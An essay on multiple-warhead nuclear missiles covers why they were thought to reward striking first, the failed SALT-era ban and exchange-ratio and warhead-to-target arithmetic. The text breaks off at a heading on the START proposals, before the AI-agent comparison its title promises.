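# Many warheads on one missile: why it was thought to reward striking first, the attempts to undo it, and what would correspond to it among AI agents

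## What a multiple-warhead missile is, and what makes a crisis unstable

A multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, or MIRV, is one of several nuclear warheads that travel on a single ballistic missile and come down on separate targets. The United States put the first missiles with MIRVs into service in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in 1974. Both countries could already destroy each other's cities, but many strategists worried about how the new missiles might affect a crisis. A multiple-warhead missile in a fixed underground launcher is both a powerful weapon against the other side's missiles and a tempting target for them. Two countries with such missiles may each have a reason to fire first. This worry eventually led to proposals, and then a signed treaty, for going back to one warhead on each land-based missile, which arms controllers call de-MIRVing.

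### The missile, the silo and the bus

A ballistic missile is powered only for the first few minutes of its flight. Its rocket stages burn out and fall away, and the payload coasts through space along an arc, like a thrown ball. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which is launched from land, takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia. A ballistic missile carried by a submarine is called a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM).

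Most ICBMs stand in silos, which are vertical shafts of reinforced concrete under a heavy door. A silo can protect its missile from everything except a very close explosion, but it cannot move, and satellite photographs show where it is.

The first ICBMs carried one warhead each. A MIRVed missile has a small extra stage on top, the post-boost vehicle or "bus", which holds the warheads, a guidance system and some thrusters. After the main rocket burns out, the bus adjusts its speed and direction so that a warhead released from it will fall on the first target. It releases the warhead, moves clear, adjusts its course for the next target and releases another. A slight change in velocity at that height moves the point of impact a long way, so the bus can reach well-separated targets, within limits, with a modest amount of fuel. An older arrangement, the multiple reentry vehicle (MRV), only scatters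 its warheads around a single target.

### Why accuracy counts for more than yield

Warheads land scattered around the point they are aimed at. Engineers measure this scatter by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around that point within which half of them land. With a CEP of 200 metres, half land within 200 metres of the aim point.

Against a city, a miss of that size hardly matters. Against a silo it can decide the result. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, in a chapter of *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (2016), edited by Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, give three variables that settle whether a warhead destroys a hardened target (its accuracy, its explosive yield and the hardness of the target) and rank accuracy first. The reason is a short piece of arithmetic. Let R be the distance within which a particular warhead wrecks a particular silo. If the misses follow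 the usual bell-shaped scatter around the aim point, and the warhead works, the chance of destroying the silo is

1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

R grows only with roughly the cube root of the yield, because the energy of an explosion spreads through a volume. Halving the CEP therefore does as much good as multiplying the yield by eight. A warhead whose R equals its CEP has a 50 percent chance, which rises to about 67 percent if the yield is doubled and about 94 percent if the CEP is halved instead.

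Green and Long report that the CEP of American missiles fell from more than a nautical mile to less than a hundred metres. By the cube rule, getting the same improvement without better guidance would have required over six thousand times the yield.

Minuteman III, the first American MIRVed missile, carried three 170-kiloton warheads, where earlier ICBMs had carried one of 1.2 megatons. By the same rule, each small warhead had about half the lethal radius of the large one. The missile was at first only marginally more accurate than its predecessor, so each warhead was less effective against a silo. During the 1970s, the air force replaced the guidance system and doubled the accuracy, which made each of the three warheads roughly as effective against a silo as the single large one had been.

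### The fear that the other side is about to fire

Strategists call an attack on the opponent's weapons *counterforce*, and an attack on cities or industry *countervalue*. A *first strike* is a counterforce attack that aims to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. A *second strike* is retaliation with the forces that survive.

The standard account of why counterforce weapons are dangerous comes from the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. *Negotiating Primacy*, a history of the nuclear arms talks of the 1980s, sets out their reasoning. Nuclear war would be a disaster for everyone, but a government convinced that war is coming anyway can gain "an enormous advantage" by striking first, because missiles it destroys on the ground can't be fired at it. Each side therefore keeps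 its forces ready to strike first or, failing that, to be "a close second", and each can see the other doing this. Schelling and Halperin feared "a war that both sides started", in which each attacked because it expected the other to, though neither had wanted war.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling had already asked whether two perfectly rational players could fall into this trap. He was interested in a "multiplier" effect, in which a small initial chance of attack grows as each player allows for the other's fear, and for how his own fear frightens the other.

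Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government rates peace at zero, being hit first as a loss of 100, and hitting first as a loss of 60. If it puts the chance of an imminent enemy attack at p, its expected loss is 100p if it waits and 60 if it attacks, so it does better to attack when p is above 60 percent. Its opponent has the same figures and knows all this, so an alarm that makes one government more nervous gives the other more reason to be nervous, which makes the first more nervous still. Now suppose that most missiles on both sides would survive an attack. Striking first then reduces the loss only slightly, perhaps from 100 to 95. The threshold rises to 95 percent because the weapons are less vulnerable, even though neither government's intentions have changed.

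*Crisis stability* means that neither side gains by striking first, even when it thinks war is likely. Schelling and Halperin used "stability" more broadly, to mean that each side has stronger reasons to hold back from war than to start one, and they wanted that balance to survive shocks and false alarms. In his 1960 essay *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argued that accidents lead to war through the decisions they trigger, so preventing accidents is only part of the remedy.

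The argument depends heavily on the figure of 60. A leader who regards any nuclear war as total ruin would set both figures at 100, and then waiting would be as bad as striking first only if an attack were certain. The model cannot settle how far real governments distinguish between degrees of catastrophe. Schelling and Halperin's advice does not depend on a precise answer, since anything that narrows the gap between going first and going second helps. They suggested that arms control should favour weapons better suited to retaliation than to surprise attack, which could survive an attack through concealment or protection. It might also limit the accuracy of offensive missiles, or ban missile defences. A defence too thin to stop a full attack might still stop the "ragged" retaliation of a country that had just lost most of its missiles, and so make it safer to strike first.

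A MIRVed missile in a silo does badly by these standards. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) borrows the description "good killer, but not a good survivor" from McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. The same warheads on a submarine may also threaten the other side's silos once they are accurate enough, but an attacker has to find the submarine before destroying it.

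### Why the United States built them

Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, made the programme public in *Life* magazine in September 1967. In a 2016 essay for the Stimson Center, a research institute he co-founded, Michael Krepon reviews the reasons that McNamara and others gave for it. Many warheads would exhaust any missile defence the Soviet Union could build, and smaller warheads in larger numbers would better match the list of targets. MIRVs were also cheap. Washington had stopped at 1,054 ICBMs, and MIRVs could double or triple the number of warheads on a missile without new silos.

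Historians still disagree about which reason came first. Kieninger holds that the Soviet anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow triggered the American programme. But by his own dates, President Johnson authorised MIRVs in January 1965 and the Soviet Union began building the system in the summer of 1966, so at the start planners can only have been responding to a system they expected. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter told the Senate in 1969 that plain MRVs were the counter to a missile defence, and that MIRVs were a response to "dispersed, vulnerable targets". This seems right but incomplete. Saturating a defence takes many warheads, but they can all fall around one place, as those of an MRV do. Ron Tammen's 1973 history of the programme, which Krepon also cites, traces the Minuteman version to 1962–63 and to the wish for an economical way of covering more targets.

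The United States also continued to justify MIRVs as a response to Soviet missile defences after those defences had been limited. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger testified in March 1974 that the United States would not deploy MIRVs if there were no Soviet missile defence. By then a treaty had confined such defences to two sites on each side, and Minuteman III had been in service for about four years.

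The air force was reluctant to adopt MIRVs. According to Green and Long, some officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and ICBMs, disliked giving up explosive yield for more warheads and distrusted the "complicated gadget" that was supposed to aim them. The air staff also saw that MIRVs would weaken its case for buying more Minuteman missiles, and it turned to MIRVs once that case was hopeless.

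The United States first flight-tested a MIRVed missile on 16 August 1968. Minuteman III entered service in 1970, followed in 1971 by the submarine-launched Poseidon, which could carry up to 14 warheads of 40 kilotons each. The first Soviet MIRVed ICBM came in 1974 and was less accurate than the US government believed. The first Soviet MIRVed SLBM came in 1979.

### The ban that did not happen

Both governments had a chance to stop this in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Satellites and radar could probably detect flight tests of a MIRVed missile, but nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile in its silo carried, and Moscow refused on-site inspections. A ban that both sides could check therefore had to come before either finished testing. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven tests of a MIRVed Minuteman, with 21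 more scheduled for the following year.

Gerard Smith, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation, wanted to propose a halt to both MIRVs and missile defences, which he called "Stop Where We Are". American interests alone could justify the halt. His agency forecast that by 1978 the Soviet Union might put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles, and 400 such missiles could then send 3,200 accurate warheads against the Minuteman silos. Even two of the staff who worked for Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, came to support Smith's idea. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and Kissinger opposed it, and Nixon forbade Smith to propose it. Kieninger, who reconstructs the episode from American archives, concludes that Nixon and Kissinger were counting on MIRVs to restore some superiority and misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union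 would catch up.

But Congress was pressing for a ban, so the White House proposed one in April 1970. It prohibited testing and deployment, allowed production, and required on-site inspection. The Soviet Union replied with a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and ruled out inspection. The American terms would have let the United States, which completed its tests that summer, keep stockpiling MIRVs, while the Soviet terms would have let the Soviet Union keep learning to make them. Smith later wrote that a cynic might suspect the two delegations of having arranged this together.

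The evidence of American bad faith is strong. Kieninger finds that Kissinger added the inspection demand because he knew Moscow would reject it. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, said the same in his memoirs, and recalled Kissinger teasing him for proposing to ban something that only the Americans had. Soviet intentions are less clear. The Soviet delegation did not bring up MIRVs at Helsinki, and Kieninger grants that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's proposal. But the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vladimir Semenov, did argue for a production ban on 27 April 1970. *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973) preserves part of his speech. He said the case for more warheads was based only on fixed silos, although there were also submarines. He added that, with early warning, the silo missiles might already have been launched by the time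 an attack arrived, which is unlikely to have reassured anyone worried about hasty launches.

The agreements that Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972 restricted missile defences and capped the number of missile launchers, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Kissinger told senators the next month that it would be extremely dangerous for either side to put "a premium on striking first". In the same briefing he described the American lead in warheads as an advantage.

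Kissinger later expressed regret. In Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), Krepon quotes him telling reporters on 3 December 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". The regret may have been real, but ignorance is a poor explanation for the decision. Krepon notes that in a July 1970 memorandum, Kissinger had explained to Nixon how vulnerable American ICBMs would become once the Soviet Union had its own MIRVs.

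Records cited by Kieninger show that Kissinger had changed his mind well before the public remark. In March 1973, a few months before Soviet flight tests, he told Alexis Johnson, who then led the American delegation, that matching the Soviet MIRVs in number or capability would do the United States no good, because "that just makes it a first strike world again".

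## The exchange ratio: how one warhead can destroy several

Kissinger's "first strike world" is one where an attack destroys more than it uses. Strategists measure this with the exchange ratio, the number of warheads an attack destroys for each warhead it uses. Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, traces the argument to a 1962 report by scientists associated with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that advises the Pentagon. Eight years before Minuteman III entered service, they warned that MIRVs would greatly increase the number of enemy missiles that one missile could destroy. Accurate MIRVs might then make a first strike realistic, particularly for a country that also had a missile defence.

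### The sum for one silo

Suppose an attacker aims n warheads at a silo whose missile carries m warheads. Each attacking warhead has the same kill probability p, and the success or failure of one has no effect on the others. The silo survives only if all n fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The attack therefore destroys m[1 − (1 − p)^n] warheads on average. Dividing by the number spent gives the exchange ratio:

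m[1 − (1 − p)^n] / n

If each warhead has a probability p = 0.8 of destroying its target silo and the attacker aims two at each silo, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If the silo holds a ten-warhead missile, the attacker destroys 9.6 warheads on average for the two it uses, a ratio of 4.8.

| Warheads on the missile under attack | Ratio with one warhead per silo | Ratio with two | Ratio with three |
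|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.44 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

Against single-warhead missiles the ratio can never exceed 1, however good the attacker's weapons are, because the attacker uses at least one warhead on each silo and can destroy at most one there. The ratio can't even exceed p, since any extra warhead sent to the same silo will often hit one that the first has already destroyed.

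The averages don't show how much less the second warhead adds than the first, since it matters only in the one case in five where the first has failed. Against a ten-warhead missile it still destroys 1.6 warheads on average, more than the one used, but against a three-warhead missile it destroys only 0.48. An attacker who cared only about the count of warheads would send two at each ten-warhead missile and one at each three-warhead missile.

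In the formula, m is the number of warheads on each of the victim's missiles. The number on each of the attacker's missiles does not appear, so a country armed only with single-warhead missiles would get the same 4.8 from attacking ten-warhead silos. MIRVs give the attacker enough warheads to cover all the silos. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, call it a "double advantage" that each missile can strike several silos and each silo may hold several warheads.

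### Two duels with the same number of warheads

Suppose two countries, A and B, each have 1,000 warheads, carried on 100 missiles with ten warheads apiece. A fires first and aims two warheads at each of B's silos, using 20 of its own missiles. If each warhead has a probability p = 0.8 of destroying its silo, the attack leaves B with about four missiles, or 40 warheads, while A keeps 800. Half an hour after the two were equal, A leads by twenty to one. B would have the same lead if it had fired first.

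If each country instead has 1,000 single-warhead missiles, an attack of any size leaves A with fewer missiles than B. To hit each of B's silos even once, A must fire all its missiles. That destroys about 800 of B's missiles, leaving B with 200 and A with none. If A fires only 500, it destroys about 400 and has 500 left, while B has about 600.

Both duels have the same total number of warheads, but in different numbers of silos. Each side therefore has ten warheads for each of the other's silos in the first duel and one in the second.

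The four surviving missiles are an average. If each silo's fate is independent of the others, there is about one chance in sixty that none survive, and about one in twenty that eight or more do. Using averages in the formula can also give wrong results. In a master's thesis on missile targeting, Roberts (1978) reported that some published calculations of kill probability used expected numbers of weapons incorrectly. For example, 150 warheads for 100 silos is an average of 1.5 per silo, and 0.2^1.5 gives a survival rate of 9 percent. But a silo cannot receive one and a half warheads. If half the silos receive one and half receive two, 12 percent survive.

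### From a good ratio to a reason to strike

An exchange ratio says nothing by itself about whether anyone would want to attack. The claim that MIRVed missiles in silos reward the side that fires first needs four premises:

1. The attacker can locate the silos and has a high chance of destroying them.
2. A favourable exchange ratio gives the attacker something worth having.
3. The victim's other forces, mainly submarines and bombers, do not cancel the gain.
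4. The victim does not launch its missiles before the attacking warheads arrive.

If all four premises hold for both countries, each has a reason to strike first and to expect the other to do the same. These are the conditions for the reciprocal fear that Schelling described. The fourth premise fails if the victim adopts a policy of launch under attack, firing its missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack destroys them. Its leaders would then have only minutes to decide.

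### How many silos an attack would destroy

Everyone agrees that silos can be located, so the argument over the first premise is about the value of p. In 1969, when Congress was debating missile defence, Albert Wohlstetter, George Rathjens and John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, each presented estimates of how many Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet attack. Davis and Schilling (1973), in *All You Ever Wanted To Know About MIRV and ICBM Calculations*, explained the variables and methods behind such estimates and tried to reconstruct how the three reached theirs.

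Estimates of this kind usually start from the chance that a functioning warhead destroys a silo, then allow for missiles that fail and for several warheads aimed at the same silo. Bunn and Tsipis give figures for the Soviet SS-19, whose six warheads each had a yield of about 550 kilotons and a CEP of about 250 metres. Such a warhead would destroy a Minuteman silo from roughly 300 metres away. With these distances, the accuracy formula gives one warhead a 63 percent chance of destroying a silo, and two warheads aimed at the same silo an 86 percent chance.

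That assumes every missile works. Bunn and Tsipis thought 75 percent a more plausible reliability, which lowers the chance for one warhead to about 47 percent and for two to 72 percent. The 72 percent figure also assumes that the two warheads come from different missiles. If they were on the same missile, one failure would lose both, and the chance would be about 65 percent.

Warheads can also disable one another on arrival, an effect called fratricide. If two arrive at the same moment, radiation from the first explosion destroys the second warhead. If the second arrives some seconds later, it meets a fireball, violent winds and debris. It is travelling at about six kilometres a second, so a particle of a few grams can destroy it. The larger particles can take 20 minutes to fall. If the attacker waits for the air to clear, surviving missiles have time to launch, and a missile rising slowly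 through the dust suffers comparatively little damage. The attacker might keep exploding warheads over the missile field to trap them, a tactic called pindown, but this uses still more weapons.

Nobody has tested fratricide in a real attack, so estimates of it are rough. Bunn and Tsipis assumed that a second wave would arrive ten minutes after the first, lose 5 percent of its warheads and have twice the scatter from re-entry. They then considered an attacker that had also slightly overestimated its accuracy, reliability and yield, and slightly underestimated the hardness of the silos. The last column below adds a systematic aiming error, or bias, of about 280 metres.

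| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Silos destroyed, no bias | Silos destroyed, with bias |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly reliable missiles | 86% | 63% |
| 75 percent reliability | 72% | 50% |
| Light fratricide | 65% | 45% |
| All the other estimates somewhat too favourable | 45% | 31% |

The errors in the bias column matter because firing more missiles does not average them away. Random misses largely even out over 2,000 warheads, but an error in the gravity data or in the mapped position of a missile field can affect every warhead sent there, so those warheads would tend to succeed or fail together. The Soviet Union flew most of its tests over 6,500 kilometres, while many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000. Nobody had ever exposed a complete silo to a nuclear explosion.

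These percentages change the exchange ratio a good deal. The 1,000 Minuteman silos held about 2,100 warheads. An attack with 2,000 warheads would destroy about 1,500 of them at 72 percent and fewer than 950 at 45 percent, so the attacker would use more warheads than it destroyed. Bunn and Tsipis found that a third wave would use another 1,000 warheads to destroy 250. But the Reagan administration proposed to put the MX, a ten-warhead missile, in 100 of the same silos, and they calculated that 200 Soviet warheads could then destroy 770 MX warheads, even with fratricide and unfavourable errors. That attack would use one large warhead and one half-megaton warhead on each silo, and the calculation assumed that the Soviet Union had fitted its best guidance to the large ones.

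The uncertainties are therefore enough to make the ratio unfavorable to an attacker when the targets are mostly one- and three-warhead missiles, but not when they are ten-warhead missiles. They also matter less as accuracy improves. Bunn and Tsipis estimated that halving the CEP would let a two-warhead attack destroy more than 80 percent of Minuteman, even with some fratricide and bad luck. The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) had similarly expected fratricide to limit an attacker to one or two explosions per silo, and existing Soviet missiles to destroy no more than 40 to 60 percent of the American ones. More accurate missiles might destroy over 90 percent, although with a one-in-twenty chance of destroying only 75 percent.

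Sources disagree on how close the Soviet Union came to this. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010), Western strategists thought that Soviet SS-18 missiles alone could destroy 65 to 80 percent of American silos, with more than 1,000 warheads left over. Podvig (2021), in *In defense of silo-based ICBMs*, says that the Soviet Union could destroy no more than about 20 percent of Minuteman silos throughout the 1970s, and that in the 1980s it could only hope to destroy more than half. He gives no calculation for these figures. But for the 1970s, at least, the first premise looks much weaker than it seemed in the American debate.

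### Canavan's model: from warheads to damage

The duels above count warheads and ignore what the warheads might do. Gregory Canavan, of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, built a model that goes a step further. Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, gives each side M missiles with m warheads each. The attacker sends a fraction f of its warheads at the enemy's missiles and the rest at "value" targets, the things other than missiles that the enemy would not want to lose. The strike on value is

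F = (1 − f)mM

Each enemy missile receives fm warheads on average and survives with probability of about (1 − p)^(fm). The victim then fires everything it has left at the attacker's value targets:

S = mM(1 − p)^(fm)

Canavan turns these two numbers into costs. A government suffers one kind of cost from the damage it receives and another from the damage it wanted to inflict and could not. For the side that strikes first, the total is

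C1 = [1 − e^(−kS) + L·e^(−kF)] / (1 + L)

1/k is roughly the number of value targets, 1,000 in his examples, and L is the weight a government gives to hurting its enemy compared with protecting itself. Because of the exponentials, each further warhead adds less damage than the one before. Swapping F and S gives C2, the cost of striking second. The stability index is C1/C2, which is near 1 when striking first brings no advantage and low when it brings a large one.

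With 1,000 three-warhead missiles on each side and p = 0.6, the attacker does best by sending about 70 percent of its warheads at silos, and the index is about 0.6. The index drops to about 0.25 if p is close to 1 and rises to 1 if p falls to 0.4. When Canavan let the attacker choose the best division of its warheads at each step, the index reached 1 only for single-warhead missiles. Against those, the attacker does best by sending only about a quarter of its force at silos, because the rest is more useful against other targets. *Exchange simulation and crisis stability* describes a separate model and reports the compatible, "rather intuitive" result that vulnerable strike forces do not improve crisis stability.

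More surprisingly, Canavan found that as he reduced both sides from 900 missiles to 100, the index for three-warhead missiles rose to within about 10 percent of the index for single-warhead missiles. He attributes this to the attacker shifting its warheads away from silos. If the result holds generally, de-MIRVing matters much less once arsenals are small.

But his equations suggest a narrower reading. With 1,000 three-warhead missiles, about 900 warheads fall on the victim's value targets and the victim sends about 440 back. With 100 missiles and 55 percent of the warheads aimed at silos, the allocation he finds best, the figures are about 135 and 66. The ratio is about two to one in both cases, and with 100 missiles the victim still loses nearly four-fifths of its warheads. The index moves towards 1 largely because neither 135 nor 66 warheads can do much damage to 1,000 targets. Most of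 each side's cost in the model then comes from doing less damage than it wants, and that shortfall is almost the same whether it strikes first or second.

For a government that cares almost entirely about its own losses, Canavan's approximation for small forces reduces the index to S/F. At the allocation above, that is about one half, which is far from stable. Canavan's finding therefore depends on how much the two governments want to hurt each other and on the number of targets staying at 1,000 while the arsenals shrink. He also compares equal numbers of missiles, so the three-warhead side has three times as many warheads. That matters less than it might seem, because the single-warhead index stays near 1 at every force size he tried.

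### A gain in warheads and a gain in safety

A lead in warheads protects a country only if it reduces what the other side can do, or will choose to do, in reply. In the first duel, A ended with 800 warheads and B with 40, but those 40 could still destroy A's 40 largest cities, which were intact before A attacked. If the attack destroys only 45 percent of the silos, the exchange ratio is still a favorable 2.25, but B has 550 warheads left to answer with.

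Canavan's index does not address this objection, because it compares going first with going second and leaves out peace. His *Analysis of Sequential Exchanges Between Vulnerable Forces* includes peace as a possible outcome. It gives each side 100 three-warhead missiles and lets them strike in stages. If both sides have the same L and it is below 1, meaning each cares more about protecting itself than about hurting the other, neither fires at any stage. If L is above 1, both fire everything they have at value targets rather than at missiles. The exchange ratio is the same in both cases, so it does not decide whether there is a war.

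The best defence of the second premise is Schelling and Halperin's point about a government convinced that war is coming anyway. For such a government, 40 warheads landing on its territory are a smaller disaster than the hundreds that might land if it waits. Strategists call reducing one's own losses in this way damage limitation. Podvig identifies it as the hidden assumption of the argument against MIRVed silo missiles. He says that limiting damage has always been the main mission of the American nuclear force, that American analysts assumed the Soviet Union thought the same way, and that there is "precisely zero evidence" of Soviet plans to attack American silos. Many Soviet war plans remain secret, so the lack of known documents does not justify so strong a claim. But he is right that the exchange ratio does not explain why a leader would strike, since a leader who regards any nuclear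 war as total ruin would see no benefit in a ratio of 4.8.

A lead might also be useful for discouraging retaliation. The Congressional Budget Office described the fear that the Soviet Union would destroy the American ICBMs, spare the cities, and keep enough missiles in reserve to destroy the cities later. An American president could still retaliate against Soviet cities but might not dare, knowing that the Soviet Union could then destroy American ones. On this view, the 800 warheads that A keeps are valuable because they discourage B from using its 40.

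This argument is coherent, but an attacker who relied on it would be betting its own cities on the victim's self-control. Bunn and Tsipis estimated that an attack on the silos would cause 20 to 40 million civilian casualties, so an American president would hardly have thought the strike had spared the population. The Congressional Budget Office also pointed out that the United States would have options besides destroying cities or doing nothing. Even without any ICBMs, it would have enough weapons to strike conventional forces or isolated economic targets and still threaten Soviet cities.

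A poor argument can still be dangerous if officials believe it. Defense Secretary Schlesinger described the probability of a massive Soviet first strike under existing conditions as "close to zero", but he worried that an apparent Soviet advantage in missiles might encourage Moscow to take risks. By the time its leaders understood that the advantage was illusory, a crisis could have gone too far. Potter observes that the same reasoning supports a ban on MIRVs, because a ban would make it harder for a "clever briefer" in either capital to persuade leaders that they could win easily. This is a respectable reason for wanting lower exchange ratios, but it concerns mistakes leaders might make, so it does not show that an attack would benefit the attacker.

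### Forces that the attack cannot reach

Potter thinks the third premise was reasonable when the 1962 report appeared but much weaker by the time the missiles existed. In 1963, submarine missiles made up 18 percent of American strategic launchers (bombers and missiles together), and both sides' submarine missiles had a short range. By 1969 the American share was 29 percent. The Soviet share was only 14 percent, and about three-quarters of Soviet strategic strength was in land-based missiles, so Potter thinks Moscow had more reason to fear American MIRVs than Washington had to fear Soviet ones. By 1975 submarine missiles made up 31 percent of each side's launchers. Schlesinger said in 1974 that even after a devastating attack, the United States could kill more than 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy more than three-quarters of Soviet industry.

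American bombers made a Soviet attack hard to time. Only missiles from nearby submarines could reach the bomber bases before the alert aircraft took off, and those missiles were too inaccurate to use against silos. According to Bunn and Tsipis, explosions at the bases would therefore have begun more than 15 minutes before the ICBMs reached the silos, giving the United States an unmistakable warning and time to launch its own missiles. The Soviet Union also could not reach American submarines at sea. More recently, Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* estimated that about 990 to 1,500 American warheads would survive a Russian first strike, and about 450 to 1,240 Russian warheads would survive an American one.

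In some models, an incentive to strike first remains even when both sides have survivable forces. Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, gave each side 500 vulnerable missiles and 250 invulnerable ones that carried two warheads each. With p = 0.8 and L = 0.6, the incentive appeared once each vulnerable missile carried more than about 3.5 warheads, even though each side had 500 warheads that the enemy could not destroy.

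In Canavan's calculation, at five warheads per missile, a government's cost was 0.33 if it struck first, 0.74 if it was struck first, and 0.38 if peace held. A government with an even chance of being first or second would expect a cost of about 0.54, so it would prefer to avoid the confrontation. It would need to be more than 88 percent sure of striking first before it wanted one. But if a crisis has already begun and one side has a chance to fire, it compares 0.33 with the 0.74 it will suffer if it waits and the other side fires first. It therefore fires, even though the cost of peace would have been only slightly higher than the cost of attacking.

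The loss for peace is 0.38 rather than zero because the model counts a government's unsatisfied wish to damage its enemy as a loss, even when nobody has fired. If L is zero for both sides, peace carries no loss and neither has a reason to attack, however many warheads each missile carries. If only one side is peaceful and faces a very aggressive opponent, the peaceful side will still strike first when it gets the chance, because it expects to be struck otherwise. Canavan adds that neither government can know exactly how the other counts its losses, so one of them may misjudge the other's intentions and fire too early.

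## The warhead-to-target ratio: counting weapons against the things they must hit

A good exchange ratio is of limited use to an attacker who has warheads for only a tenth of the silos. The warhead-to-target ratio measures whether an attacker has enough warheads. It is the number of warheads one side could use against the other's weapons, divided by the number of separate places those warheads must hit, called aim points. In an attack on ICBMs, these are mostly silos.

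One ratio can favor the attacker when the other does not. Suppose again that each warhead has a probability p = 0.8 of destroying its silo. If an attacker with 50 warheads faces 100 silos holding ten-warhead missiles, the warhead-to-target ratio is only 0.5, but the exchange ratio is 8, because the attack destroys 400 warheads for the 50 it uses. The victim still has 600. Now suppose the attacker has 1,000 warheads and the victim has 100 single-warhead missiles. The attacker can send three warheads at each silo, and on average less than one missile survives. The exchange ratio is only 0.33, but the victim has lost almost everything and the attacker still has 700 warheads. One warhead per missile is therefore little protection against an opponent with many times more warheads.

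### The two sides in 1983

In January 1983, President Reagan asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired air force general, to recommend what to do about American ICBMs. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) estimated that the Soviet Union had over 5,000 ICBM warheads against 1,047 American launchers, a ratio of about 4.8. The United States had about 2,150 warheads against nearly 1,400 Soviet launchers, a ratio of about 1.5. Soviet planners could therefore aim two warheads at every American launcher and have about 2,900 left, while American planners could aim one at every Soviet launcher and a second at only about half of them.

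The count should include only warheads capable of destroying their targets. The commission thought that only the 550 Minuteman III missiles were reasonably accurate, and that even these could seriously threaten only a small share of Soviet hardened targets. The Minuteman IIIs' 1,650 warheads give a ratio of 1.2. Counting only the SS-18 and SS-19, the large missiles that worried the commission most, hardly changes the Soviet ratio. In his 2008 RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, the retired air force general Glenn Kent lists 308 SS-18s with ten warheads each and 330 SS-19s with six each, for a total of 5,060 warheads.

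The commission concluded that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all the American silos with part of its ICBM force. Bunn and Tsipis were much more doubtful. A high warhead-to-target ratio does not resolve this disagreement, because fratricide and shared aiming errors limit how much extra warheads aimed at the same silo raise the chance of destroying it. Once the ratio exceeds two or three, additional warheads mostly add to the attacker's reserve.

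### How a reduction can raise the ratio

If two countries have the same number of warheads and put m of them on each missile, the ratio is m, whatever the total. Halving the number of missiles on both sides leaves the ratio unchanged, but putting the remaining warheads on fewer, larger missiles raises it.

Suppose a treaty allows each side 2,500 land-based warheads. The table shows what happens at p = 0.8 if one side attacks with two warheads per silo, where it has enough.

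| Warheads per missile | Aim points | Warhead-to-target ratio | Attacker's warheads left | Victim's warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 10 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 833 | 3 | 834 | 100 |
| 1 | 2,500 | 1 | 0, after one per silo | 500 |

With ten-warhead or three-warhead missiles, the victim keeps 4 percent of its warheads. The larger missiles leave the attacker with a much bigger reserve.

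Two countries with 5,000 warheads each on three-warhead missiles have a ratio of 3. If they agree to halve their warheads and then move the rest to ten-warhead missiles, the ratio rises to 10, although each country has half as many warheads.

### Why the treaties counted launchers

The 1972 agreement and the second SALT treaty (SALT II) of 1979, which the United States never ratified, both capped missile launchers, which satellites could count. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces pointed out that a cap on launchers gives each side a reason to put the largest possible missile in each launcher and as many warheads as possible on each missile. Cost also favors large missiles, because a few of them need fewer expensive guidance systems than many small ones.

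The treaties cannot have started the process, since the United States had capped its own ICBMs and deployed MIRVs before the first treaty. But a limit on launchers, whether set by a treaty or a government, makes adding warheads to each missile the obvious way to expand an arsenal. SALT II also limited each ICBM to ten warheads, which kept the ratio from rising as far as it might have, but it gave neither side a reason to replace large missiles with small ones.

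In the early 1960s, at an arms control seminar in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Kent had proposed a different limit, on each side's total destructive power. A country allowed 800 units could build 100 large missiles with eight units each or 800 small ones with one each. An attacker would have to hit eight times as many targets if the missiles were small, so Kent expected both sides to choose small ones. Others at the seminar objected that nobody could check the yield of a Soviet warhead without very intrusive inspections. Kent replied that satellites could measure a missile's size, and that its volume was a good enough guide to what it could carry.

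The SALT negotiators counted missiles regardless of size. According to Kent's RAND memoir, an SS-18 could lift about 8,000 kilograms of payload and a Minuteman II about 700, but each counted as one. In the early 1970s, Kent led an interagency group that assessed four American options for the talks, all of which limited the number of missiles. He added a statement that none was satisfactory. Paul Nitze, the defense secretary's representative, sent it on, and the White House shelved the whole report.

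Kent's proposal would have removed the treaty's reward for large missiles, but not the savings on guidance systems. He devised it before MIRVs existed and assumed that each missile carried one warhead. Under his rule, a government that cared more about cost than about survival might still have built large missiles with ten warheads each.

### The START proposals

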